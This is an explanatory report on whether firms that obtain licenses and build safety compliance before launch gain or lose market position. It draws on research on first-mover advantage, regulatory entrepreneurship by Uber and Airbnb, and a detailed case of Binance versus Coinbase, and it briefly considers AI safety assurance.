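# Does building safety compliance before launch cost or win market position?

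## What is being compared, and how is success measured?

Governments require some businesses to get permission before they trade. A bank needs a license to take deposits, an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, and in most large cities a taxi driver needs a permit. The applicant pays lawyers, hires people to check customers or test equipment, and may wait years with nothing to sell. A rival that launches without permission avoids that expense and delay, at least for a while, and may also win the customers. People have long disputed whether the firm that waited ends up behind or ahead. Since about 2010, there have been many test cases in crypto, fintech (financial services sold through software), ride-hailing and telehealth (medical care by phone or video). In each industry, some firms got permission first while close competitors launched without it.

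### Two courses and the ground between them

License-first means obtaining the permissions a business needs, and building the controls they require, before selling at scale. Boeing did this with its 737 MAX airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified the plane in March 2017, and the first airline put it into passenger service two months later. Boeing had no lawful alternative. Companies have a real choice in the gray zone, where an activity's legality is unsettled or the law against it isn't enforced. Daily fantasy sports were in the gray zone around 2015. Customers of two American sites, DraftKings and FanDuel, paid to enter contests by picking line-ups of real athletes, and the states disagreed over whether this was a game of skill or gambling.

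"Legalize later" means growing in a legal gray zone first, then obtaining licenses, settling with the authorities or getting the law changed. Pollman and Barry's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) groups DraftKings with Uber and Airbnb as companies that changed the law this way. The title is their term for a business plan that depends on changing the law. In a 2017 Oxford Law Blogs post, the two legal scholars recount that DraftKings and FanDuel paid millions to settle investigations and mobilized their users to help secure legislation that let them operate.

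Launching without a license is tempting because of the enforcement lag, the time between the launch and the first penalty or order that limits the firm's business. If that lag is three years, the firm has had three years of sales that a rival waiting for its license has not. This gain has to be compared with the retrofit cost, which is how much more it costs to add controls to a running business than to build them in at the start. A payments firm that skipped identity checks, for example, may have to go back to a million existing customers, some of whom will not answer, when it could have checked each one at sign-up.

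Few firms fully comply before launch or leave compliance entirely until afterward. The British fintech Revolut sold accounts and cards for years under a lighter permission, which let it issue electronic money but not run a bank. It received full approval for its UK banking license in March 2026, as Martin (2026) reported in *Revolut Secures Full UK Banking Licence After 5-Year Battle*. By August it was moving customers to the new bank, as Walker (2026) reported in *Revolut switches customers to bank accounts*. Revolut looks late compared with a rival that held a banking license from early on, but cautious compared with a crypto exchange such as Binance, which grew worldwide before it held licenses in many of its markets. Coinbase, which collected American licenses early, also looks cautious compared with Binance. Other firms design the app and find the customers while a partner bank holds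 the deposits under its own license and answers to the supervisor for them. Whether a firm counts as complying early or late therefore depends on which rival the analyst compares it with and which license the analyst treats as the one that matters.

### Having a license, obeying the rules, being safe

People often run these three together, and a firm can have any one of them without the others.

Monzo, an app-based British bank, had a license but broke its terms. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, fined it £21.1 million for inadequate controls against financial crime between October 2018 and August 2020. Monzo had even accepted some customers who gave a well-known London landmark as their address. In August 2020 the regulator ordered an independent review and barred the bank from opening accounts for high-risk customers, but Monzo signed up more than 34,000 of them by June 2022. Its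 customer base grew from about 600,000 in 2018 to over 5.8 million in 2022, so the fine works out at roughly £4 for each customer gained. That figure excludes what Monzo spent on the review and on rebuilding its controls, and no one knows how many of those customers it would have won with sound controls. Still, a study that coded Monzo simply as "licensed" would credit getting a license first with growth that came partly from breaking the license's terms.

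Whether or not the Boeing 737 MAX complied with the rules, its certificate was poor evidence of safety. Boeing and the FAA both said the plane was compliant, but two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both accidents involved software that could push the nose down on a faulty reading from a single sensor. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," Peter DeFazio, the chair of the investigating committee, said in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, took the compliance of a plane that crashed twice as proof that the regulatory system needed repair. The plane may not have complied, though, because that claim came from Boeing and the agency that had approved its work, and the same investigators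 faulted Boeing for a lack of transparency.

The reverse case, good work that owes little to a license, is harder to document because nobody keeps a register of competent unlicensed firms. The closest evidence comes from home repairs. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied transactions on a large American platform where customers hire tradespeople. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to whether the platform had verified a license. Stricter state licensing requirements were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with higher demand or customer satisfaction. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of safety, since a homeowner can be happy with wiring that later causes a fire. But the study is direct evidence about what customers pay for, and it gives reason not to assume that a license attracts buyers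 by itself.

Artificial intelligence enters the comparison through the third of these, safety. Safety assurance is the testing, documentation and outside review that give others grounds to believe a system is acceptably safe. An AI developer might pay outside specialists to try to get dangerous instructions out of a new model, publish what they found, and delay the release until the fixes work. In most countries a developer of general-purpose AI needs no license to launch, so it largely decides for itself how much of this to do, and a competitor that does less can ship sooner. Payments and ride-hailing founders in the gray zone were in a similar position, so those industries look like useful evidence. Assurance is harder to measure than licensing, though, because a company either has a license or doesn't, and the date it got one is known, while assurance comes in degrees and developers have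 no agreed standard for when they have done enough.

### Measuring market position

Market position here means a firm's share of sales or users, and how well it keeps that share when rivals or rules change. Share can be measured in several ways, and the results can conflict. Suppose two invented payment firms compete in a market of ten million users. Alder got its licenses before launching, serves businesses and charges a 1% fee. Birch launched in a legal gray zone, serves students and charges 0.3%. After three years, they stand as follows.

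| | Alder (license-first) | Birch (gray zone) | All other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 2 million (20%) | 6 million (60%) | 2 million (20%) |
| Payment volume | $30 billion (30%) | $50 billion (50%) | $20 billion (20%) |
| Revenue | $300 million (60%) | $150 million (30%) | $50 million (10%) |
| Valuation by investors | $2.4 billion | $3 billion | |

Birch leads by a wide margin on users and has half the volume, but Alder earns twice as much. Investors still value Birch more highly, at 20 times its revenue versus 8 times for Alder, because their valuations reflect what they expect to happen, including whether a regulator will shut Birch down. A valuation is therefore a poor way to check whether those expectations were right.

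Competition authorities face the same difficulty when they judge mergers. The European Commission (2024), in its notice on market definition, usually starts with the value of sales. It adds the volume of sales where one firm sells far more cheaply than the others, since value alone would understate that firm's weight. Where customers pay nothing, as on many digital platforms, it can use active users, downloads or transactions, and in transport it can count trips. It also treats market share as only one sign of strength, alongside barriers to entry and network effects.

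A network effect is the gain in a product's value to each user as more people use it. Birch's six million users matter most if people can send money only to others on the same app, because those users will attract more and Alder will struggle to catch up. If any account can pay any other, Birch's user count matters much less, and Alder's revenue is the better guide to market position.

The choice of measure has skewed research on a related question, which scholars have studied for four decades: whether the first firm into a market gains a lasting advantage. The questions overlap because a firm that skips the license usually gets to market earlier than one that waits. *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* (VanderWerf and Mahon, 1997) pooled the statistical tests in that literature. Tests that measured success by market share were much more likely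 to find an advantage for early entrants than tests that used profit or survival, partly because the first seller starts with the whole market, whatever happens afterwards. Tests that used none of the methods critics had questioned found an advantage no more often than chance would produce. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* recounts how two critics, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, long urged researchers to look at profits as well. When William Boulding and Markus Christen did so in 2003, they found that going first lowered long-run profits on average.

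Profit would be the best measure for this question too. Most of these firms were private for years and published little, so this report has to rely on market share and survival more than it should.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

Even if most of an industry's leading firms today started in the gray zone, that isn't enough to show that starting there is an advantage, because a list of current leaders leaves out the firms that started there and closed.

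The measured advantage of being first can depend heavily on whether failed firms are counted and which firms are classed as pioneers. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used old periodicals and books to identify the first firms in 50 product categories, from safety razors to video recorders. In the 36 categories with good enough records, 47% of the pioneers had failed. The pioneers' average market share was 10% with failures counted as zero and 19% among survivors. Earlier studies, which used databases of surviving businesses, had put it at about 30%. Some of the gap between 19% and 30% probably came from people misremembering who was first. In one of those databases, 52% of firms described themselves as pioneers, including several in the same category. Magazines of the 1960s called Howard Johnson's the pioneer of restaurant franchising, but most people would now name McDonald's.

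VanderWerf and Mahon, by contrast, found little evidence that leaving out failed firms changed whether a test detected an early-mover advantage. Both results can be true, because leaving out failed firms may seldom turn a finding of no advantage into a finding of advantage, yet still nearly double the advantage's apparent size. A founder deciding whether to wait for a license needs to know how large the advantage is.

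The comparison between license-first and legalize-later firms omits failures from both groups. An unlicensed exchange that authorities closed in its second year drops out of the tables, which makes legalizing later look more successful than it is. A startup that ran out of money while its license application was pending never entered them, which makes getting licensed first look more successful than it is. Nobody can tell in advance which group of missing firms is larger, so both the size and direction of the error are unknown.

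A second distortion is the selection effect, in which a comparison misleads because firms that chose one course already differed from those that chose the other. Pollman and Barry observe that the firms best placed to challenge the law are well funded, well connected and able to scale quickly. Those traits also help firms grow fast for ordinary reasons. If such firms mostly choose the gray zone, that choice will look like a cause of growth even where it contributed nothing. The bias can also favor compliance, when only rich firms can afford licenses and their money, rather than the licenses, drives their growth. The problem is well documented among early entrants. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 1992 study by William Robinson, Claes Fornell and Mary Sullivan that found pioneers and followers were different kinds of company before they entered.

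Golder and Tellis's own results need the same caution. They found that "early leaders", which entered on average 13 years after the pioneers, failed only 8% of the time and held 28% of their markets. These figures overstate how well later entrants do, because Golder and Tellis defined an early leader as the firm with the largest share while the market was first growing. The group therefore includes only firms that had already succeeded and leaves out the many followers that entered at the same time and failed.

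The ideal comparison is between a firm that built safety compliance before launch and the same firm had it not, but nobody can observe both. The closest substitute is an outside event that pushes similar firms to make different choices, such as a licensing rule that takes effect in one state but not in its neighbor. Studies of such events deserve more weight than any number of paired success stories.

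The end date of a comparison can change the winner even when the firms are well matched. In the invented market, if a court in year four bars Birch from the country where it does half its business, and those customers move to Alder, Alder ends up with 55% of the payment volume and Birch with 25%. If Birch instead settles and keeps its customers, the year-three result stands, and Alder's licenses look like an expense that gained it little. Real reversals can take longer. In the 16 post-war categories that Golder and Tellis could time, pioneers led for a median of five years, though a few very long runs raised the average to 12. The European Commission normally collects at least three years of market shares, but a three-year window would have ended while most of those pioneers were still ahead.

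## How could early compliance cost or win market position?

### What waiting costs

A firm that gets its license before launching loses time, and how much this hurts depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. When Alder and Birch, the two invented payment firms, start out, Birch launches at once, while Alder applies for its license and waits 18 months. If users of either app can pay anyone, Alder loses little more than 18 months of sales. If Birch's users can pay only one another, the network effect works against Alder for as long as it waits. By the time Alder launches, most of a new customer's friends use Birch and none use Alder, so Alder has to pay people to switch.

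A rival can widen its lead by selling at a loss. DraftKings and FanDuel handed much of their revenue back to players as prizes, and each spent more than $100 million on television advertising. According to Pollman and Barry, they were signing up tens of thousands of users a day before New York's attorney general ordered them to stop in November 2015. A fantasy sports company that had waited for the states to agree on whether the game was legal would have missed that growth.

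Licensing costs are also largely fixed. They rise little with sales, so they fall hardest on small firms. A hypothetical compliance program that costs $10 million a year would cost $10 per customer for a firm with a million customers and 50 cents for one with 20 million. Pollman and Barry give a real example from Utah, where a person who wanted to braid hair for money needed nearly two years of schooling and $16,000 in tuition. A full-time stylist might earn that back over a career, but someone braiding hair on weekends probably would not.

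Building to fit a rule can also leave a firm with the wrong product. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) explains that officials write rules around the kinds of business they know, and a new kind may not fit even if nobody meant to exclude it. A 500-room hotel has full-time staff who can meet the fire inspector, but a homeowner who rents out a spare bedroom ten days a year may be at work when the inspector calls. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (Michael Kang, 2024) describes stricter rules in Miami-Dade County, where passengers had to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and pay a minimum fare of more than three times the hourly taxi rate. A firm that designed its app around those rules would have sold a slow, expensive service, and in 2016 the county scrapped much of its regulation of hired cars.

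Biber and colleagues list four things a regulator can do with a new business model: block it, exempt it, apply the old rules to it, or write new ones. A firm that already complies with the old rules benefits if the regulator blocks its unlicensed rivals or holds them to the same standard. If the regulator exempts them, the firm has spent money on compliance for nothing, and if the regulator writes new rules, the firm may have to pay for compliance twice.

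### What early compliance can win

The home-repair study by Farronato and colleagues suggests that ordinary customers may not care much about a license. The larger commercial gain probably comes from organizations that refuse to deal with unlicensed firms. A bank answers to its own supervisor for the money passing through a payments company's accounts, so it has good reason to ask for the license before opening them. Hospitals, insurers and government departments may do the same with their suppliers. A firm without the license cannot bid for that business, however good its product is. These buyers are few but spend heavily, so a firm like Alder can earn more than Birch with far fewer users. The advantage shrinks if an unlicensed rival can work under a partner's license.

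Early compliance also avoids the cost of retrofitting controls. But waiting lets a firm add only the controls that the final rules require. Retrofitting therefore costs most where the requirement is settled and applies to every customer record, as with identity checks, and least where officials are still deciding what to require.

When the authorities do act, a compliant firm can keep trading and pick up its rivals' customers. In Austin, Texas, in 2016, Uber and Lyft withdrew after losing a public vote on the city's rules by 56% to 44%, and a few smaller ride-hailing companies that accepted the rules filled the gap. Kang reports that most residents had little trouble without the two big firms. But Uber and Lyft then got the state legislature to override the city's rules, which the smaller companies' advantage had depended on.

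Compliance may also let a firm take part when officials rewrite the rules. The Dutch transport ministry declined to work on new taxi regulations with Uber while the company's UberPop service, which used drivers without taxi licenses, was breaking the existing ones. Robert Hughes, in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, cites the episode as evidence that operating illegally can backfire. The Netherlands did not legalize the service, and Uber eventually closed it.

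### Rules that burden rivals

A firm that already meets a standard can profit if the government imposes it on everyone else. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. In the older theory of how a large firm drives out competitors, predatory pricing, the firm reduces their revenue by selling below cost until they leave, then tries to recover its losses. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) set out an alternative in which the firm increases their costs instead.

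Suppose a new audit rule adds $3 to small firms' cost per sale but only $1 to a large firm's, because the large firm already does most of the work. The small firms raise their prices or sell less, and the market price goes up by $2. The large firm then earns $1 more on each sale it keeps. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, summarize why raising rivals' costs is a more credible threat than predatory pricing, because the large firm gains in the short run, even if its rivals stay in the market.

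They also note that traditional research concentrated on variable costs, which rise with each sale. A license is mostly a fixed cost, so it may have little effect on the prices of rivals that already have one. But it can still keep small firms from entering the market, leaving fewer competitors for a firm that got its license before launch.

A company can hinder its competitors without a regulator. In 1914 the aluminum producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from its competitors, though it bought no power from those utilities itself, according to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, a 1987 magazine article. Legislation can have the same effect, and *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) applied the idea to it. A 2014 French law barred app-based car services from showing customers where the cars were before they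 booked, and required drivers without another booking to return to base between rides. Hughes, who defends many taxi regulations, could find no purpose in these rules except to protect taxi companies.

Firms that break a rule can also end up shaping its replacement. Many American states required carmakers to sell through independent dealers, and Tesla opened its own showrooms anyway. New Jersey then changed its law, but only for makers of zero-emission vehicles that the state had licensed before 2014. Washington State chose the same cutoff. Pollman and Barry point out that in practice both laws let in only Tesla. The laws shut out Elio Motors, for example, which was planning a $6,800 car. Rules that raise rivals' costs therefore favor whichever firm has influence when legislators draft them, which may not be the firm that complied first.

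### Growing too big to ban

A firm in the gray zone can also try to make enforcement less likely. Pollman and Barry distinguish regulatory entrepreneurs from ordinary corporate lobbyists by when they set out to change the law. American banks pushed for years against limits on where they could open branches, but they already had a legal, profitable business. A regulatory entrepreneur needs a change in the law or its enforcement from the start, and a reliable promise not to enforce the existing statute is just as useful as a new one.

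The firm first launches quickly on a generous reading of the law. Its lawyers can argue that whoever wrote the rules could not have had the new technology in mind. The firm then tries to grow "too big to ban", so that closing it would anger many voters. The investor Yishan Wong, whom Pollman and Barry quote, explained that time favors the company because incumbents have to notice the threat, and officials then have to debate, draft, pass and enforce a response. Wong expected Airbnb to become a viable global business before officials finished.

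If regulators do act, the company mobilizes its users, as Uber did through its app. In 2015 Airbnb spent $8.4 million fighting Proposition F, a San Francisco ballot measure that would have tightened limits on short-term rentals. More than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors, and voters rejected the measure by ten points. Both companies also did ordinary lobbying.

Pollman and Barry think the strategy suits only some businesses. The firm must be able to add users quickly, which a software company can do at almost no cost but an advertising agency cannot. It needs frequent contact with those users, and preferably their addresses, so that legislators hear from their own constituents. Appealing to both rich and poor users also helps, because American policy changes more often when high earners want it to, and people with modest incomes are more sympathetic figures in advertisements.

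The effect of early compliance depends as much on the law as on the business. A company can treat fines as an expense, but its executives take the risk of prison more seriously. In some states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, which made mobile payment companies more cautious. City and state rules are easier to change than national ones because a company can choose where to challenge them first and its spending has more influence. Two months before the 2013 election, candidates for mayor of New York had spent about $30 million, compared with about $7 billion spent on the 2012 federal elections.

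Popularity also helps less in court. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both lost federal copyright cases and went bankrupt. Kang adds that the strategy offers little protection wherever private parties can sue, since a competitor has no reason to care how popular the defendant is. Exceptions include the makers of video recorders, who won their copyright case in the Supreme Court, and Federal Express, which obtained the deregulation of air cargo in 1977, a year after it began lobbying hard. Pollman and Barry attribute Federal Express's success partly to luck, because its largest competitor had changed sides.

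Writing in 2016, when Uber and Airbnb were private and losing money, they derived these conditions from the same companies they use as examples. Their article explains how the strategy works but cannot show how often it fails. The electric scooter companies Bird and Lime were a later test. They met the first two conditions, reaching 125 cities and 10 million rides within about a year and dealing with riders through an app. But the scooters blocked sidewalks, and the companies had no large group of drivers whose income depended on them. When Santa Monica moved to regulate them, the companies switched off their scooters and urged riders to protest at City Hall, but this didn't work. Despite their fast growth, they were not popular enough to prevent regulation, and Kang reports that cities went on to cap and impound scooters without much backlash.

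### When the gray zone pays

This example uses invented figures to combine these costs and gains. A firm can launch now in the gray zone or wait three years for its license. Launching now earns $60 million a year in head-start profit, or $180 million in all. The customers who stay after licensed rivals arrive are worth another $150 million. Adding controls later costs $40 million more than building them in at the start. The gain over waiting is therefore 180 + 150 − 40 = $290 million.

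Suppose that any enforcement comes at the end of the third year and costs the firm $500 million in fines, refunds and legal fees. If the probability of enforcement is *p*, the expected gain in millions of dollars is 290 − 500*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.58. A firm that cares only about expected profit would therefore launch even if it thought enforcement slightly more likely than not.

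Changing the assumptions moves the threshold a long way.

| Case | Gain without enforcement | Loss if enforcement comes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $290M | $500M | 0.58 |
| Authorities halt sales after one year | $290M | $620M | 0.47 |
| Penalty falls due five years later | $290M | $310M | 0.93 |
| Forced closure, owners pay everything | $290M | $1,000M | 0.29 |
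| Forced closure, owners have limited liability | $290M | $680M | 0.43 |
| Extra customers leave only after enforcement | $290M | $650M | 0.45 |
| Extra customers leave in any case | $140M | $500M | 0.28 |

Earlier enforcement shortens the head start. If the authorities halt sales after one year until the license comes through, the firm loses two years of head-start profit as well as the $500 million. Later enforcement helps the firm because a distant payment costs less in today's money. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $500 million due in five years costs about $310 million today. If it is due in six years, it costs about $282 million, which is less than the gain from launching, so the firm would launch even if it knew that enforcement would come. Delay doesn't reduce the cost if the penalty grows at the discount rate, which could happen if fines rise with each year of illegal sales.

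Closure costs more than a fine because the firm also loses the business it would have had by waiting. Say that business is worth $390 million. The owners lose that, the $150 million in extra share and the $500 million, but save the $40 million retrofit, for a net loss of $1,000 million. Many firms could not pay that much. With limited liability, the owners lose only what the company would have been worth, which is $390 million plus the $290 million gain, or $680 million.

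A startup that would run out of money before its license arrived gains nothing by waiting. Its owners lose nothing more if it is closed, so operating in the gray zone is the better choice unless closure is certain. This helps explain Pollman and Barry's observation that startups take such risks more readily than established companies, which have a profitable business to protect.

The lasting share is the least certain number in the calculation. Golder and Tellis found that pioneers often lose their lead, and customers who came for low prices may leave when prices rise. If they all leave as soon as licensed rivals arrive, the gain drops to $140 million and the threshold falls by about half.

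The firm's calculation leaves out harm to users. If missing identity checks let fraudsters take $300 million from customers, the threshold would stay at 0.58 unless the firm had to pay for those losses. If it had to repay every customer whether or not a regulator acted, the $290 million gain would become a $10 million loss, and launching early would never be profitable. The calculation also leaves out benefits to users, such as lower prices, except where the firm can turn them into profit. It can show that operating in the gray zone is profitable for the firm, but not whether the launch does more good than harm.

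### Breaking the law to change it

Kang's legal defense of the strategy rests on those benefits to users. People cannot judge a service they have never tried, and officials who enforce old rules strictly may shut it down before the public has heard of it. Some of those rules mainly protect incumbents. New York limited the number of taxis through permits called medallions, whose price fell from over $1 million in 2013 to under $200,000 by 2016 as ride-hailing spread. A company that launches without permission forces the government to decide, with voters watching, whether a rule still makes sense. Kang likens this to a referendum, which the company can lose. He borrows the idea from property scholars Eduardo Peñalver and Sonia Katyal, who argued that squatters and civil rights protesters had improved the law by breaking it. But he concedes that Uber and Airbnb were wealthy, profit-seeking companies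 without the protesters' moral purpose.

Hughes objects that this lawbreaking is unfair to competitors and to other citizens. Every business expects others to respect its property, and the law defines what that property includes. On his account, it includes the right to compete only against firms that follow the same rules. When an illegal rental takes guests from a hotel that meets the city's regulations, the hotel's owner loses something, much as if the landlord had stolen from the hotel. A company cannot fairly demand protection from theft while it ignores its rivals' legal rights.

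He makes an exception for laws that no reasonable person could defend, such as those requiring racial segregation. Otherwise, he thinks a business must obey a regulation it dislikes if the business relies on its own large or complex property rights, well-informed people can reasonably think the rule is just, and citizens have a real chance to argue about it through the political process. Where that process is badly flawed, people excluded from it may be justified in breaking an unjust law, but a company with money and connections still has to use the process.

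Both men claim to be defending the public's say over the law. Kang thinks the launch gives people a voice on rules they would otherwise never have noticed. Hughes replies that it can make their voice worthless. If a tenth of a city's residents ignore a ban on short-term rentals and inspectors cannot find the apartments, the ban fails even if hotel owners have persuaded the other nine-tenths to support it. Kang's argument works best where officials can still enforce the rule after the public has decided. New York eventually restricted Airbnb strictly, but by then residents had spent years complaining about rents and noise. Hughes's objection is strongest for rules that depend on voluntary compliance.

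Philadelphia is a harder case for Hughes. Another ethicist, C. Young, argued that Uber was justified in operating there illegally because taxi owners had too much influence over the regulator. Hughes answers that Uber could have gone to the state legislature, since it was already spending heavily on lobbyists by 2014 and the legislature did change the law in 2016. Uber's defenders can reply that legislators listened only because so many people were already using the service. Hughes accepts that Uber may have been entitled to launch while the law was unclear, but says it should have stopped once a court ruled in 2015 that the taxi rules applied. A firm that followed this advice could operate under unclear law only until a court settled the question. In the invented example, a ruling after one year would cut the firm's head-start profit from $180 million to $60 million.

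## Did licensed crypto firms beat unlicensed ones?

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, operated for more than six years before American authorities limited its business. It opened in July 2017 and agreed to its first American penalty in November 2023. An exchange holds customers' money and tokens, matches buyers with sellers and charges a fee on each trade. Binance served more than a million Americans without registering in the United States and declared no headquarters anywhere. Its main licensed rival, Coinbase, had opened in 2012 and obtained licenses from American states. Binance soon passed Coinbase in worldwide trading and has stayed far ahead, through a guilty plea and a $6.3 billion theft. Coinbase kept the American market and avoided criminal charges.

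### How Binance overtook Coinbase

Coinbase briefly led the industry after the fall of Mt. Gox, once the usual place to trade bitcoin, according to Weiss (2023), in *Coinbase stock surges 18% in a week*. It listed few tokens because American regulators might class a token as a security, which only a registered exchange may trade. Binance eventually offered more than 160, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), Binance's settlement with the US Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering laws. Coinbase sped up its vetting and added tokens such as Dogecoin, but by then it was catching up with Binance. In 2021 Binance handled $9.5 trillion of trades and Coinbase reported $1.7 trillion.

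In a post reproduced in DL News' *Does Coinbase benefit from Binance's guilty plea?*, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote, "You can't launch every product that customers want when it's illegal." He added that Coinbase had moved more slowly than others after it listed its shares in 2021.

Binance could easily have registered with FinCEN, but complying with the duties that came with registration would have been much harder. A registered money transmitter must check who its customers are, watch their transactions and report suspicious ones. For years, Binance let people open an account and trade with only an email address. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, admitted knowing that identity checks would drive some customers elsewhere, and told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission," according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to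 Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*.

The law was clear. FinCEN had explained in March 2013 guidance, four years before Binance opened, that crypto exchanges were money transmitters. Binance had to register by January 10, 2018. It was in the gray zone only because nobody enforced the rule against it.

Binance prolonged that situation by concealing what it was doing. In 2019 it announced that it would block Americans from its main site and opened a separate exchange for them, Binance.US, which did register. But until January 2021, a visitor with an American internet address could keep using the main site by certifying that they were not American. Binance told a state regulator in August 2019 that it blocked such visitors. Its employees also phoned their most valuable American customers and helped them move their holdings into new accounts under offshore companies.

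In 2019, the high-volume traders whom Binance called VIPs produced between two-thirds and three-quarters of its trading volume, and American VIPs at times paid 15 to 20% of its fees. One American VIP accounted for 12% of all trading on the site in October 2020. Large traders also post many offers to buy and sell, which narrows the gap between buying and selling prices and lets ordinary customers trade more cheaply. Because of this network effect, the American VIPs brought in more than their own fees.

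It is hard to know how much of Binance's lead came from breaking the law. Binance said most of its fees came from outside the United States, so it might have passed Coinbase even if it had blocked Americans from the start. It also offered derivatives, which are contracts on a token's price, and its founder had written software for the Tokyo stock exchange. Because of these differences, comparing the two exchanges may not isolate the effect of breaking the law. Merrick Garland, the attorney general at the time, said Binance became the largest exchange "in part" because of its crimes.

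### What the guilty plea cost

In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to register and violating sanctions. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, including a $1.8 billion fine and $2.5 billion in forfeited money. FinCEN also announced a $3.4 billion penalty, but adding the two totals would count some money twice, because the Justice Department agreed to credit about $1.8 billion of Binance's payments toward its settlements with other agencies.

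The Justice Department put Binance's profit from American users at more than $1.6 billion between August 2017 and October 2022, and the penalty was about 2.7 times as large. If those users had contributed only their own fees, serving them illegally would have lost Binance about $2.7 billion. To come out ahead, Binance needed their trading to attract at least that much profit from customers elsewhere. That seems possible, since $2.7 billion is less than 0.03% of the value of the trades Binance handled in 2021 alone. The long delay before enforcement also made the penalty cheaper, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

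This comparison leaves out harm to other people. Binance caused $898 million in trades between Americans and users in Iran, which violated sanctions, and criminals used the exchange to move ransom payments.

Binance also faced consequences that are harder to measure in money. Zhao resigned and later served four months in prison. His successor as chief executive, Richard Teng, had been a financial regulator in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. FinCEN required a "complete exit from the United States" and appointed a monitor for five years, while the Justice Department required one for three. DL News reported that the monitor could see any record it asked for and question any employee about compliance. Binance had to accept this oversight as part of its compliance retrofit while serving customers all over the world.

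Binance kept its business outside the United States, and its customers there mostly stayed. Kaiko's *Who's the Winner After Binance's Settlement?* (2023), an analysis by a company that sells crypto market data, compared trading before and after the settlement was announced. The volume of offers on Binance close to the market price had risen since the first news of a settlement. Some bitcoin trading moved to other exchanges, but the biggest gainer was Bybit, an offshore exchange in Dubai, whose share rose in every hour of the day. In one of those hours, Binance's share fell 4% while Bybit's rose 50% and Coinbase's rose 34%. Coinbase gained most outside American trading hours. In the week after the settlement, Coinbase told customers that an American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had subpoenaed it for information related to Bybit.

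When the authorities punished an offshore exchange, another offshore exchange picked up much of the business. Investors had expected Coinbase to gain more. Its shares rose 18% in the week of the plea and 75% over a month, although crypto markets were recovering generally at the time. Aaron Unterman, a consultant, told DL News that the outcome was good for exchanges that had followed American rules, but that they had long lost market share because of those rules.

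### Regulators sue both companies

Coinbase's licenses did not protect it from a lawsuit by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The agency sued Binance on June 5, 2023 and Coinbase the next day. The SEC (2023) alleged that since at least 2019 Coinbase had run an exchange, a broker and a clearing agency without registering any of them, and that some of the tokens it listed were securities. Coinbase's state licenses covered money transmission, which is a different activity under a different law. Coinbase disputed the charges, and the outcome was uncertain because the courts had not settled when a token counts as a security.

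In January 2023, New York's financial regulator fined Coinbase $50 million for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls and required it to spend another $50 million on improving them.

A change of government ended both SEC cases. The SEC (2025) dropped its suit against Coinbase, the licensed firm, on February 27, 2025, saying that a new task force was working on rules for the industry. It dropped its suit against Binance, the unlicensed firm, about three months later, on May 29, "as a policy matter" (SEC, 2025).

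In October 2025, President Trump pardoned Zhao. Crypto executives had given millions to groups supporting Trump's campaign, and Binance had reportedly worked with World Liberty Financial, a crypto company run by the president's family (Weiss, 2025, *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao*). *Trump pardons billionaire Binance founder* (Semafor, 2025) reported extensive lobbying by Zhao and the company. The pardon did not appear to cover Binance, which had already agreed to pay. Trump also pardoned the founders of another exchange, BitMEX, who had pleaded guilty in 2022 to similar failures.

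Licensing did limit how badly things could go. Coinbase fought the SEC for 20 months and got out of the case without a fine, and its chief executive kept his job and stayed out of prison. Zhao was pardoned only after he had been in prison. But the policy change helped both Coinbase and Binance, so a firm that had paid for licenses hoping the government would shut down its unlicensed rivals did not get that result.

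FTX opened in 2019, moved to the Bahamas, and grew into one of Binance's largest rivals. It collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money after FTX had passed billions of dollars of it to a trading firm owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He was sentenced to 25 years in prison. FTX had a license in the Bahamas, so its failure had more to do with fraud than with operating unlicensed, and it is another reason not to treat a license as proof of safety.

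OKX, another large offshore exchange, pleaded guilty in February 2025 to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and paid more than $500 million. Two months later it opened a licensed exchange in the United States. OKX had grown before it was licensed there, and unlike Binance it kept the right to serve Americans.

### What happened to Binance's share

Published figures for Binance's market share vary widely because data companies divide its trading by different totals. The first row below comes from FinCEN. The next two come from Kaiko, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Binance’s Grip on Crypto Loosens as Market Crash Rattles Faith* (2026), and the last comes from another data company, CoinGecko, as reported in EconoTimes' *Binance’s Q3 Spot Market Share Rose to 42.7%, CoinGecko Says* (2026). Spot trading means buying the token itself, and a centralized exchange is one that a company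 runs.

| Binance's share of | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spot trading on all centralized exchanges | About half (2021) | About 60% (2022) |
| Bitcoin spot trading worldwide | 77% (peak) | 27% (February 2026) |
| Spot trading in all tokens | 52% | 32% (February 2026) |
| Spot trading on the ten largest exchanges | 38.7% (second quarter of 2026) | 42.7% (third quarter of 2026) |

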